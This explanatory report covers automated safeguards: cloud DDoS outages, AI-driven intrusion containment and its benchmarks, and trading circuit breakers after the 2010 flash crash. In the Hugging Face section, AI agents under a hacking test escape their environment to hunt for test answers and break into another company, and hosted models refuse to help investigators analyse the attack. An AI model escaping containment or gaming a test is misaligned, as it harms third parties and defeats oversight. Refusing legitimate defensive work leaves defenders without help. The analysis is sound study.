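|---|---|
| 11:47 | Staff detect a problem with Azure's web portal |
| 12:10 | Monitoring links it to one European site, and network engineers join the investigation |
| 12:55 | Engineers confirm the congestion and start to reroute traffic |
| 13:58 | Most customers have recovered |
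| 16:15 | Engineers find a device in Europe that is still attracting traffic despite an instruction to stop |
| 16:58 | They reissue the instruction, but the device is unreachable |
| 17:50 | They begin to remove the device from the network |
| 19:32 | They finish removing it |
| 19:43 | Service returns to normal |

Detection took two minutes, but confirming what was wrong took over an hour. A faster alert would therefore have saved almost no time.

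Microsoft's first public statement gave a different explanation. The Stack's *A DDoS attack triggered Azure outage* (2024) quotes the company's initial finding that an error in implementing its defences "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it". The reviews replace this account with one in which the configuration fault was a weakness in Microsoft's network setup, but the attack had already ended when the outage began. SecurityWeek, citing the BBC, lists water utilities, courts and banks among the organisations affected.

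The first repair also had side effects. Microsoft applied a revised version in Asia Pacific and Europe, confirmed that the side effects were gone, and then extended it to the Americas. The company later added the missing configuration so that a mitigation problem in one part of the world could no longer spread to others. It also planned better checks for invalid configurations and better monitoring of protection systems that keep handling traffic after losing contact with the control plane.

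### Fast rules and slow recovery

A rule on one server can at worst disable that server, and neighbouring servers can take over its work. But a Flowspec rule can reach every router at once, including those that would otherwise carry the diverted traffic. Cloudflare's dosd filters run on individual servers, which reduces this danger but does not remove it, because the servers share their fingerprints worldwide.

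Software on servers can also fail everywhere at once. In another incident, Cloudflare traced stuck processes on servers across its network to a newly deployed DDoS rule. At the peak, 3.45% of web requests failed. Cloudflare's traffic management brought errors back to normal by 19:27. Engineers identified the rule as the likely cause at 19:29 and had fully disabled it by 19:34. The failure was far smaller than the one in 2013, and engineers could still use the network to remove the rule.

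In 2013 and 2020, the rules spread while each network was still working, but engineers had to send the repairs over the network after it had broken. Some of the work could also go only as fast as people could make telephone calls and walk to machines.

Automatic recovery did not always help. In 2013 the rebooted routers failed under the traffic, and at CenturyLink each new session brought back the rule that had broken the previous one. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) describes a similar loop in an outage unrelated to DDoS, which affected its AI services in Sweden on 29 September 2026. An automatic health check restarted any service instance that could not reach its database. The restarts left fewer instances to handle requests, so the rest became overloaded and failed the check too. The outage lasted almost six hours, and the service began to recover only when engineers changed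 the health check.

### Staged rollout and rule validation

In a staged rollout, a change goes first to a few machines or sites, often called canaries, and reaches the rest only if those stay healthy. If Cloudflare had tried its 2013 rule in one data centre first, it would probably have lost only that data centre. A trial on a few of CenturyLink's routers would probably have exposed the faulty rule too, because those routers would have lost their BGP sessions. Staging would not have prevented the Azure outage, because no new rule was spreading, but it did make the repair safer.

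Testing a rule in one data centre first delays protection at the others. If engineers watch the rule there for two minutes, a 45-second attack is over before the other data centres receive the rule. Prince's proposal to apply rules only where they are needed avoids this delay, but it offers less protection against a faulty rule when an attack reaches most of the network.

Staging also protects only against changes that go through it. Microsoft reports that in October 2025 its protection system at first blocked faulty data from spreading through Azure Front Door. Staff then did a manual clean-up that bypassed the system, and the data spread beyond the canary sites. Microsoft had a similar failure on 30 September 2026 with routine updates to network gateways. These updates normally roll out gradually, but a temporary restriction had paused them. When the restriction expired, many updates resumed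 within a short period and overloaded the control plane.

Rule validation automatically checks a rule's contents before any router receives it, much as a pre-trade control checks an order. It takes a fraction of a second, so it is practical even during a short attack. In 2013, a check that compared the rule's packet length with the network's maximum of 4,470 bytes would have rejected the rule. At CenturyLink, a check could have rejected any rule that matched BGP's own packets. CenturyLink did have filtering mechanisms, but they failed, so operators also need to test their checks, for example by submitting a deliberately bad rule in a test network.

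At Azure, validation could have found the configuration fault well before the attack, without time pressure. The fault was already present and became harmful when traffic was diverted in an unusual way.

### Automatic rollback and a separate management network

Automatic rollback returns a system to its last working configuration when a change causes trouble. Restarting a router does not do this if the router then reloads the same bad rule. In 2013, rollback would have removed the cause of the crashes on any router that could still restart, but the first data centres to return would still have had to handle the whole network's traffic. CenturyLink's routers already discarded the rule each time a session broke, but they also needed to reject it when it arrived again. The company's configuration change eventually made them do so.

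Rollback can work before anyone understands the fault. During the gateway failure of September 2026, some of Microsoft's gateways could not retrieve their configuration from the control plane. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they loaded the last known good version from their own storage, and they had restored their connections by 22:36. Engineers did not identify the change that had slowed the control plane until 23:55. They then reversed it in one region, checked the result, and continued with the others.

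The Azure outage of 2024 is a harder case because the step that failed was a return to normal. Microsoft could design each site to restore its default routes whenever it loses contact with the control plane, but then a power cut during an attack could switch off the protection.

A separate management network lets staff reach equipment without going through the network that the equipment runs. CenturyLink's outage is probably the clearest case for one, because the fault disrupted the sessions through which routers normally receive corrections. Even with one, overloaded routers might have responded slowly. At Cloudflare, how much it would have helped depends on why the management ports were unreachable, which Prince does not explain. If the routers had frozen completely, staff would have needed a way to cut and restore their power remotely.

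At Azure, a second connection to the European site would have helped only with its own power supply. It might also have let engineers reach the device that failed to follow its instructions. Because they couldn't reach it, they spent an hour and 42 minutes removing it safely from the network.

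## AI agents that contain network intrusions

In an intrusion, the attacker already controls a machine or an account inside the network and uses it to reach others. Security teams contain the intrusion by cutting machines off from the network, disabling accounts, changing firewall settings, or wiping a machine and rebuilding it from a clean copy. A DDoS filter, by contrast, drops packets, and its rule expires when the attack ends. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) point out in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that many companies automate containment with playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known sign of attack appears, without a person in the loop.

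Isolating a machine disrupts the work that depends on it, even if the machine was never compromised. The disruption can outlast the alert, because the machine stays offline until a timer or a person reconnects it. An attacker may also be able to take a company's payment server offline without breaking into it, by generating suspicious traffic that causes the company's own defence system to isolate it.

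### Microsoft's automatic attack disruption

Microsoft's security software, Defender, includes a feature called automatic attack disruption, which Microsoft describes as having three stages. The software first combines signals from computers, user accounts, email, collaboration tools and cloud applications into a single incident. A strange login alone is weak evidence of an attack, for example, but the evidence is much stronger if files on three machines are then encrypted. The software next works out which machines and accounts the attacker controls, and finally acts against them. It uses several kinds of machine learning for this, including small language models.

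It can take four main actions:

- **Contain a device:** block communication to and from a suspicious machine.
- **Isolate a device:** cut a compromised machine off from most of the network, while keeping its connection to the security services that staff need to investigate it. The isolation has a time limit. Microsoft still labels this action a preview.
- **Contain a user:** stop an account from reaching protected machines, without disabling it everywhere.
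- **Disable a user:** suspend the account itself.

Microsoft says it keeps confidence at "99% or higher" for containment actions, based on data from real customers. It uses "confidence" to mean precision, the share of detections that are real attacks. If the figure is right, at most one containment in 100 is a mistake. Microsoft's own experts help decide which detections count as correct, and the company gives no figure for missed attacks or for how long a mistaken containment lasts. The 99% figure is an average, so a customer with old or unusual software could see more mistakes, as with Cloudflare's filters.

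New detectors first run in audit mode, and Microsoft releases them gradually if they meet its standards. Customers can exclude particular accounts, IP addresses and groups of devices from automatic responses. Microsoft's *Exclude assets from automated responses in automatic attack disruption* lists five levels of automation for a device group. The highest lets the software act alone, and the lowest turns automatic responses off. The three in between require approval for changes to core system folders, for changes outside temporary and download folders, or for every change. Customers must open a support case to opt out entirely, and they still receive alerts if they do.

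Microsoft advises against exclusions because they weaken the protection. Excluding a server prevents the software from isolating it by mistake, but also from isolating it during a real attack.

Security staff can reverse any of the automatic actions by finding it in a central list and choosing "Undo". According to Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action*, they can do this once they have dealt with the risk and finished investigating. An employee whom the software locks out by mistake on a Friday night may therefore have to wait for somebody to investigate before getting the account back, and miss work in the meantime.

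### Learning defenders in simulated networks

Microsoft trains its models mainly to recognise attacks. Other researchers want software to learn how to respond as well, usually through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones improve its score. Rice and colleagues know of no company that uses a response policy learned this way on a live network.

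Many of these researchers test their programs in the CAGE challenges, a series of competitions in which a defender protects a simulated network from a scripted attacker. Early results looked excellent. *Autonomous Network Defence using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a winning program that lost at most 8.09 points on average over 100 steps, in a contest where the penalty for a compromised operational server was 10 points per step.

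The fourth challenge, CAGE 4, is harder. A team of defending agents protects a company network for 500 steps. The team loses points when simulated employees cannot work or reach a service, and when the attacker completes a damaging action. Scores are negative, and closer to zero is better.

Rice and colleagues reran the two CAGE 4 defenders whose code and trained models are public. KEEP scored -191.34 and H-MARL Expert scored -131.34, both close to their published results. They then changed the attacker so that it took control of machines faster and spent more of its time doing damage. In paired tests of the original and modified attackers, KEEP's score fell from -187.32 to -1,115.65 and H-MARL Expert's from -136.43 to -842.76, about six times the original losses. Some of the increase would have occurred with any defender because the new attacker was more destructive, but a good score against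 one scripted attacker is still a poor guide to the losses another could cause.

The scores are also hard to interpret. The simulator deducts a point each time a defender orders a machine restored from a clean copy, but the challenge's published reward tables omit this penalty. It accounts for 40.3 of the 50.89 points between the two defenders, so most of H-MARL's lead came from ordering fewer restores. Only 45.6% of KEEP's restores were correct by its own criterion. The direct penalty for a needless restore is one point in the simulator, but on a real network such a restore could destroy a day's work.

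Chance also affects scores. Two runs of the same defender on the same 100 episodes differed by up to 14.9 points, while first and second place on the challenge's leaderboard were only 4.65 points apart.

Rice and colleagues also tested a simple form of supervision, in which a scripted rule sent corrections to the defenders. If an agent was still busy with its previous action, the simulator discarded the correction without reporting an error. Holding each correction until the agent was free improved the scores by 25.3 points for KEEP and 27.6 for H-MARL. Against the more destructive attacker, the improvements were 172.7 and 316.3 points. No human supervisor took part, but a person overriding an automated defence would face the same problem and would need confirmation that the order took effect.

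### From the simulator to working machines

Defenders trained in a simulator often perform worse outside it. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) cites experiments in which as few as 66% of transfers succeeded when defenders moved to an emulated network, which runs real software but has no real users. One reason is that simulators often don't model employees' activity realistically. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) explains that a defender trained without ordinary users may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

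*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) tested incident response agents on 37 virtual machines running Windows and Linux. Automated users did office work while an automated attacker tried to complete an intrusion within two hours. The defenders could power off a machine or cut it off from other parts of the network. The researchers measured the defenders' performance by combining the damage from the attack with the disruption from the defence.

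A set of handwritten rules stopped the attacker but caused a lot of disruption because it acted on every alert. One program trained in simulation also stopped the attacker, with consistently less harm overall. Five people experienced in reading security logs did best, mainly because they handled false alarms better than any of the programs.

The sample of people was small, and a two-hour attack gave them time to think. A faster attack might have reversed the result. But the programs' weakness with false alarms is serious for containment, because each one can take a working machine offline. The handwritten rules would also be easy to exploit, since an attacker could get any machine shut down by triggering an alert on it.

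### Language models and the attack on Hugging Face

Language models are newer to this work. *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (2025) was the first study to put them alongside reinforcement-learning agents in CAGE 4. Language models can write out reasons for their actions, so the study also proposes ways to analyse those reasons. A person could review the reasons after an incident.

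In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used language models against a group of AI agents that had broken into its systems. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, and the agents left their test environment to look for the test answers. They compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, according to OpenAI's technical report.

Language models helped Hugging Face detect the intrusion. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company explains that a model sorts its security alerts and that connecting several signals revealed the attack. This mattered because, as the training organisation SANS notes, each early probe was too minor to be escalated on its own. A defence that contains only activity with at least a 99% chance of being malicious would probably have let those probes pass.

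The detection did not lead to a fast response. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* reports that the system connected the signals but failed to alert the on-call team. The intrusion had spread over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face then used AI agents to reconstruct the intrusion from the more than 17,000 recorded events the intruder left, which included decoys. The company says this took hours instead of days. The first language models it tried, which other companies hosted, refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2,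 a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and now advises other defenders to have a model they can run themselves tested and ready before an incident.

AI's role in containing the attack is less clear. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's "security team and agents" with detecting and stopping it. Hugging Face's disclosure lists the measures it took, such as rebuilding machines and replacing stolen credentials, but does not attribute any of them to software acting alone. The case is therefore good evidence for using AI to detect and analyse attacks, but weak evidence for letting it contain them without approval.

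People also had more time to respond to the attack than the phrase "machine speed" suggests. Forlini puts the number of actions at 17,600 between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 2.4 a minute, and most of them failed. Nobody could have read them all as they happened, but a responder who received an alert on the Saturday could have started disconnecting machines that day.

OpenAI staff received an early warning. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious activity inside the company's research network. Staff traced it to a test of hacking abilities, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after another alert, staff took a compromised internal service offline, but hacking tests resumed two days later. OpenAI shut the tests down only after further alerts on 19 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already over. Stopping the June test might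 not have prevented the attack, because later tests could have led to the same result. But staff had days to act, and a faster alert would not have helped them recognise how serious the activity was.

### Granting autonomy action by action

Since containment actions differ so much, a company can decide separately for each one whether the software needs approval. The two properties that matter most are reversibility, which is how fully and quickly the company can undo the action and its effects, and reach, which is how many people and systems a mistake would affect.

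| Action | Effect of a mistake | How to undo it | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one outside address | One customer or service loses contact | Remove the block | Act at once |
| Disable one employee's account | One person cannot work | Re-enable the account | Act at once, then alert staff |
| Isolate a shared server | Everyone who relies on it loses access | Reconnect it, though missed work remains | Decide beforehand for each server |
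| Restore a machine from a clean copy | Recent data and evidence may disappear | Often impossible | Ask first |
| Rewrite settings across the network | The whole organisation may go offline | May require access to the equipment itself | Test, then ask |

The same type of action can have a small or large effect depending on its target. Disabling an account may stop a hospital's whole booking system if a program uses that account to run it. Many small actions can also add up to an outage, as when an agent isolates 500 laptops in a minute. An hourly cap on actions, like the limits on a trading program's orders, would contain the damage from both a faulty detector and an attacker who sets off false alarms on purpose.

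The main objection to requiring approval is that waiting also does harm. Attackers can move between machines in minutes. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 the security company Sysdig said it had documented the first ransomware attack run entirely by an AI agent. Ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. A company without backups may never recover its files, so the damage from doing nothing can be harder to undo than isolating a machine.

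The company can reduce this conflict by having software impose a short, narrow restriction immediately and then ask a person whether to extend it. The person still makes a real decision, but the attacker gains no time in the meantime. This works only if somebody answers. If the restriction expires before anyone responds, the attacker can continue, and if it never expires, a false alarm can keep a server offline all weekend.

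### A hospital server

In an invented example, an alert suggests that an intruder controls a hospital's records server. The software can isolate the server at once or leave it running for 15 minutes while an engineer checks. The losses below include an estimate of harm to patients.

- If the attack is real, cleaning the server costs £200,000 whenever the isolation begins.
- If the attack is real and the hospital waits, there is a 40% chance that the intruder reaches other servers, which costs another £1 million. The expected cost of waiting is therefore £200,000 + 0.4 × £1,000,000 = £600,000.
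- If the alert is false, immediate isolation costs £60,000 in disruption before an engineer reconnects the server. Waiting costs nothing.

Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real. The expected costs are:

Isolate at once: £200,000 × *p* + £60,000 × (1 − *p*)

Wait: £600,000 × *p*

The two are equal when *p* is about 13%. Above that, the hospital should isolate the server at once, so requiring 99% confidence would be far too cautious here.

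A third option is to block the server's connections to other servers immediately but leave the wards' access open. Suppose this costs £5,000 in disruption and cuts the chance of spread during the 15 minutes from 40% to 10%.

| Probability that the attack is real | Isolate at once | Wait 15 minutes | Restrict, then check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £74,000 | £60,000 | £35,000 |
| 50% | £130,000 | £300,000 | £155,000 |
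| 99% | £198,600 | £594,000 | £302,000 |

Now suppose the wards use the server to check drug doses, and staff need 15 minutes to switch to paper records. Losing the server without warning adds £500,000 in expected harm, whether or not the attack is real. Immediate isolation then costs £698,600 at 99% confidence, more than waiting. It would cost more than waiting even at 100% confidence, because a better detector cannot reduce the harm from losing the server suddenly. Restricting the server's connections is now the cheapest option in every row.

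The hospital can make this choice in seconds only if it has already recorded which servers the wards cannot lose without warning and which connections it can safely cut, because an alert does not include this information.

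## The flash crash of 6 May 2010 and the trading halts that followed

A trading halt can break a chain of harmful automated orders, but it also stops people who need to buy or sell from doing so. The current US rules on halts go back to the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the stock market, already down that day, fell another 5 to 6% in about four and a half minutes and regained most of the loss in the next fifteen.

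### Minute by minute

The crash began in E-minis, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. E-minis trade only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, and each was worth about $55,000 at the time.

The US regulators for futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. According to their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), worries about Greek government debt had unsettled the market since the morning. By 2:30 p.m. the value of orders waiting to buy E-mini futures had fallen from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion.

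At 2:32 a fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, identify the company as Waddell & Reed. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. For an earlier sale, the company had combined manual trading with programs that took price and time into account, and selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

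| Time (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The program starts to sell |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | Fast traders sell about 2,000 of the E-minis they have bought, and the price falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | The price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | Orders to buy fewer than 1,050 contracts remain, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange pauses trading in E-minis |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price steadies |
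| 2:49 | Shares in the consulting company Accenture, at $39.98 three minutes earlier, trade at one cent |
| 2:50 | Accenture is back at $39.51 |
| 3:08 | E-minis are nearly back at their price before the drop, and most shares have recovered |

The fast traders in the table are firms whose programs buy and sell many times a second. They bought some of the contracts sold early on, then began selling them, largely to one another, which the regulators' staff likened to a game of hot potato. In the 14 seconds before the pause they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half of the total volume, but ended with only about 200 more than they started with.

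The selling program responded to that volume by selling more. If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would sell 1,800 in the next. If fast traders pushed the volume up to 60,000 by trading among themselves, it would sell 5,400, even though no new buyers had appeared. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000. A minimum price, set before the program started, would have stopped it from selling on the basis of volume alone.

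An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic triggered the pause. Many investors leave stop orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, so one sale can set off the next. Stop Logic checks whether such a chain would move the E-mini's price by more than six index points, which was then a little over half a percent. If so, it pauses trading for five seconds. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause. An auction then sets the price at which trading restarts.

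According to the regulators' staff, selling pressure eased during the pause and buyers came back. Five seconds is too short for a person to respond, so any benefit must have come mostly from other programs sending new orders.

The pause covered only E-minis, and many individual shares kept falling. Schapiro (2010), who chaired the SEC, told the Senate that Procter & Gamble fell about 36% and 3M about 18%. Some trades took place at a cent, and Apple briefly traded at almost $100,000. These prices came from stub quotes, which market makers posted to meet a formal duty to quote while expecting nobody to trade on them. Once the real quotes were gone, an order to sell at any price was filled at the stub quote.

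That evening the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40. This protected many small investors, but it could cause losses for firms that had stepped in to buy, and no trader knew during the crash what cutoff the exchanges would use. Suppose a share was worth $40 at 2:40, and a firm buys 1,000 shares at $15 and sells them at $30, for a profit of $15,000. The exchange cancels the purchase because its price was more than 60% below $40, but the sale stands. The firm must now buy 1,000 shares at $40 to deliver what it sold at $30, and it loses $10,000.

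### Why market makers withdrew

On 6 May market makers' inventory limits were far too small to absorb the $4.1 billion sale of E-mini contracts. *The Flash Crash*, a 2017 study by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every E-mini trade that day and on the three days before. Among accounts that bought and sold constantly while holding little, it classed the 16 busiest as "High Frequency Traders" and the rest as "Market Makers". Together the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts, or about $330 million.

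Kirilenko and colleagues cite a model by Huang and Wang which predicts that market makers will keep too little capacity to absorb a large, temporary wave of selling, because being ready to trade all day is costly. In the model, market makers buy more only after the price has dropped enough to pay them for the extra risk.

In the stock market, many firms' programs also automatically stopped trading once prices had moved more than a preset amount. This rule is sensible because a sudden fall might mean that the firm's data feed is faulty or that other traders have seen bad news first, and staff need time to find out which. However, it causes problems when many firms follow it.

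Suppose ten market makers each bid for 1,000 of a company's shares. The highest bid is £10.00, the next £9.95, and so on in steps of 5p. An investor sells 8,000 shares. If every firm keeps its bid in place, the last share sells at £9.65, a fall of 3.5%. Now suppose every firm withdraws when the price has fallen 2%. The first five firms buy 5,000 shares, the price reaches £9.80, and the other five cancel their bids. The next bid is £7.00, from a pension fund hoping for a bargain, and the remaining 3,000 shares sell there. The price has fallen 30%.

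None of the five firms made a mistake by leaving the market. If the company had just admitted to fraud, leaving would have saved each firm from buying shares for far more than they were worth. Controls inside one firm, such as those that failed at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022, cannot solve this problem because no firm can keep the others in the market.

A duty to quote offers only limited protection. The E-mini market had no such duty, and market makers in the stock market could meet theirs with stub quotes until the SEC banned such quotes later in 2010. The London Stock Exchange's 90% requirement of 2012 would have allowed a market maker to be absent for 51 minutes of an eight-and-a-half-hour day, which is longer than the 36 minutes the flash crash took from the first sale to the recovery.

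### The dispute over causes

Kirilenko and colleagues tested whether the fast traders behaved differently during the crash. They compared changes in each group's inventory with changes in price, second by second, on the three ordinary days and then during the fall. The relationship changed for the market makers but not significantly for the fast traders. Thirteen and a half minutes is a short time in which to detect a change, but the same test detected one for the market makers.

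Fast traders can do harm in a falling market even if they behave as usual. On the ordinary days, they did 34% of the buying that took the best available offer, but 58% of it in the last 100 contracts before that offer rose. They were buying at the old price just before it went up, as in the races that Aquilina and colleagues later measured in London. They sold in much the same way before prices fell, both on 6 May and on other days. Kirilenko and colleagues blamed fast traders more in earlier versions of the paper. In December 2010 they judged that fast traders had made the fall worse, and in 2014 they wrote that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding to trade ahead of others.

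Aldrich and colleagues used the full record of orders, including those that never traded, and found it consistent with the regulators' explanation that a very large sale in a weak market caused the crash. They are less sure why the price recovered. As the crash began, reports of trades in SPY, the largest fund that tracks the S&P 500, started to arrive increasingly late. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began labelling them as late, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could tell again which prices were current. The five-second trading pause happened at almost the same moment, so the crash is weaker evidence for circuit breakers than it first appears.

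In April 2015, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, on American charges. Sarao had been spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them, to give others a false picture of supply or demand. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), on 6 May 2010 his program kept $170 million to over $200 million of sell orders in the E-mini market, between 20 and 29% of all orders to sell, and changed them more than 81,000 times so that they would not be filled.

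Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance of orders, and had to pay more than $38 million. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) describes his cooperation with the government before the sentencing as extraordinary.

Sarao's conviction does not settle whether his spoofing caused the crash. His program cancelled its orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall. It also kept them at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and Aldrich and colleagues found little or no link between orders that far away and later prices. An expert for the government, Terrence Hendershott, had argued that such orders might have been partly responsible. The British judge who approved the extradition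 doubted Sarao's role in the crash, according to Fortune's *Soon to be extradited flash crash trader faces 350 years in jail* (2016), but noted that the day of the crash was only one of 400 trading days in the case.

Aldrich and colleagues conclude that it is "highly unlikely" that Sarao caused the crash. They add that if one fairly small trader could have caused it, the market would be alarmingly fragile. Whether or not he did, catching spoofers afterwards would not have protected the market from a large sale by an honest investor.

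### Price bands and market-wide halts

US exchanges now use Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD), which keeps trades in each share within a band around its recent price. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) sets out the current limits. The band is 5% either side of the average price over the past five minutes for large companies and the more actively traded funds, and 10% for most other shares. Shares at $3 or less have wider bands.

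Under the Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) Plan, shares in a large company with a reference price of $25.00 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If sellers push the lowest offer down to $23.75, the shares enter a limit state and a 15-second countdown starts. If buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or the sellers cancel, before the countdown ends, trading continues. Otherwise the exchange that lists the shares halts trading in them for five minutes and can extend the halt by another five.

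The bands move with the price, so they stop sudden falls but allow slow ones. If the five-minute average falls to $24.60, the new 5% band runs from $23.37 to $25.83. The reference price changes only when the average has moved by at least 1%, and the band widens to 10% in the last 25 minutes of the day. Under these rules, Accenture could not have traded at a cent in 2010, because the lower limit of its band would have been about $38.

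In 2025 shares entered a limit state 97,195 times. There were 10,763 trading pauses, about 43 a day and 11.1% of the number of limit states, so in most cases the limit state ended during the countdown without a pause. The committee also counted more than a million "straddle states", in which either the best bid or the best offer is outside the band while the other is inside it. The exchange may pause trading in a straddle state but does not have to. Straddle states began about 11 times a minute during the trading day, too often for staff to judge each one.

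The committee sees no need to change the bands. Its members, the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulator, run the system themselves. The committee's counts cannot show how far prices would have moved without the pauses.

Market-wide halts deal with falls that affect everything at once. Webull's *Circuit Breaker*, a broker's guide for customers, gives the thresholds, which exchanges measure from the previous day's close of the S&P 500. If the index closed at 7,000, they would be:

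| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 6,510 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 13% | 6,090 | 15-minute halt | No halt |
| 20% | 5,600 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

In 2010, a market-wide trading halt required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, and the flash crash did not trigger one. Today's rules would have halted the market, because the S&P 500 was down more than 8% at its lowest point.

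Neither safeguard applies overnight, when US exchanges are about to start trading shares. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) creates separate price bands for 9 p.m. to 4 a.m., which the exchanges expect to start using on 6 December 2026. The lower limit is 20% below the lower of the closing price and the 7:45 p.m. price, and the upper limit is 20% above the higher of the two. A share that closed at $25 and traded at $26 at 7:45 p.m. could move between $20.00 and $31.20.

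Reaching a night-time limit does not trigger an automatic pause. The listing exchange can halt the share if orders keep arriving outside the band, and the share then stays halted until the session ends. Exchange staff therefore decide whether to halt trading at the hours when the fewest people are watching, though the band still blocks the worst prices automatically. The SEC calls the arrangement a first step, and the exchanges will propose permanent rules once they have data.

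### August 2015, January 2016 and March 2020

On 24 August 2015, after a sharp fall in Chinese shares, US prices dropped as soon as trading opened. The single-stock system paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds, an average of nearly three times each. The market-wide halt did not trigger because the S&P 500 was never down much more than 5%, although one large fund that tracks the index traded as much as 26% below its previous close.

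The trading pauses probably made funds even harder to price. A market maker works out a fund's value from the shares the fund holds, and trades those shares to limit its own risk. When some of the shares are paused or have not opened, it can do neither with confidence, so it bids much less or withdraws. Each pause protected one security but removed information traders needed to price others.

Exchanges later changed how they set the first price bands of the day. If a share opens without a trade, they now use the previous day's close as the reference price, instead of a price based on the opening quotes, which can be far from any sensible price.

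China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% fall in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index reached both thresholds on 4 January, the first day of trading. It reached both again on 7 January, and the market closed after about a quarter of an hour of actual trading. The regulator suspended the circuit breaker that evening.

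The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to do it at once, before the market shut. But investors also had other reasons to sell, including a weaker currency and the approaching end of a ban on sales by large shareholders. On 11 January, with no circuit breaker in force, the index still fell about 5%.

The American market-wide halts were first triggered under the present thresholds in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time. The fall never reached the next threshold, 13%. The index finished those days down 7.6%, 9.5%, 12.0% and 5.2%, so prices went on falling after three of the halts. On 16 March the halt came about a second after the market opened.

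A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged in 2021 that these halts had calmed the market, and it recommended keeping the thresholds. The halts were orderly, and the market reopened each time without a repeat of the problems of August 2015. It is harder to tell whether they reduced the losses, because investors were responding to real news, which a pause gives them time to consider but does not change.

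### The magnet effect

A circuit breaker may draw the price towards the level at which trading halts, which is known as the magnet effect. Traders who fear that a halt will prevent them from selling later sell now, and this pushes the price down towards that level. Subrahmanyam set out the theory in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), showing that a breaker can make prices more volatile and a halt more likely.

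Evidence for the magnet effect, in which prices speed up as they near a limit, is mixed. In *The magnet effect of price limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, which could move at most 7% a day, sped up strongly near the upper limit but only weakly near the lower one. This fits poorly with the usual explanation that fear of being trapped drives the effect. In *On the magnet effect of price limits* (2007), Abad and Pascual found no magnet effect in Spain, where reaching a limit leads to an auction of a few minutes.

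The difference may lie in what traders stand to lose. Most lose little by missing a few minutes of trading, but a trader who must raise cash that day can be badly hurt if the market stays shut until the next. In China, a further fall of two percentage points after the first halt closed the market for the day, whereas in the United States it takes a further fall of six points to trigger a second halt, which lasts only 15 minutes.

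Researchers also struggle to measure the effect. A price that falls quickly towards a threshold looks the same whether the threshold attracts it or bad news drives it, and the cases that reach the threshold are by definition the largest falls. The best comparison would be with equally bad days in the same market without a breaker, but China's single 5% fall on 11 January is far too little evidence for that.

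### The crypto crash of 10 October 2025

Cryptocurrency exchanges have no common circuit breaker. On 10 October 2025 President Trump announced an additional 100% tariff on Chinese goods, and bitcoin fell from about $122,000 earlier that day to below $105,000. Many smaller coins lost more than half their value within an hour.

The data company CoinGlass counted more than $19 billion of liquidations in 24 hours, the most on record, affecting about 1.6 million traders. CoinGlass thought the true figure was higher because Binance, the biggest exchange, reports only some of its liquidations. Traders' own losses were smaller than the total, which measures the full size of the positions that exchanges closed, because traders had borrowed much of the exposure.

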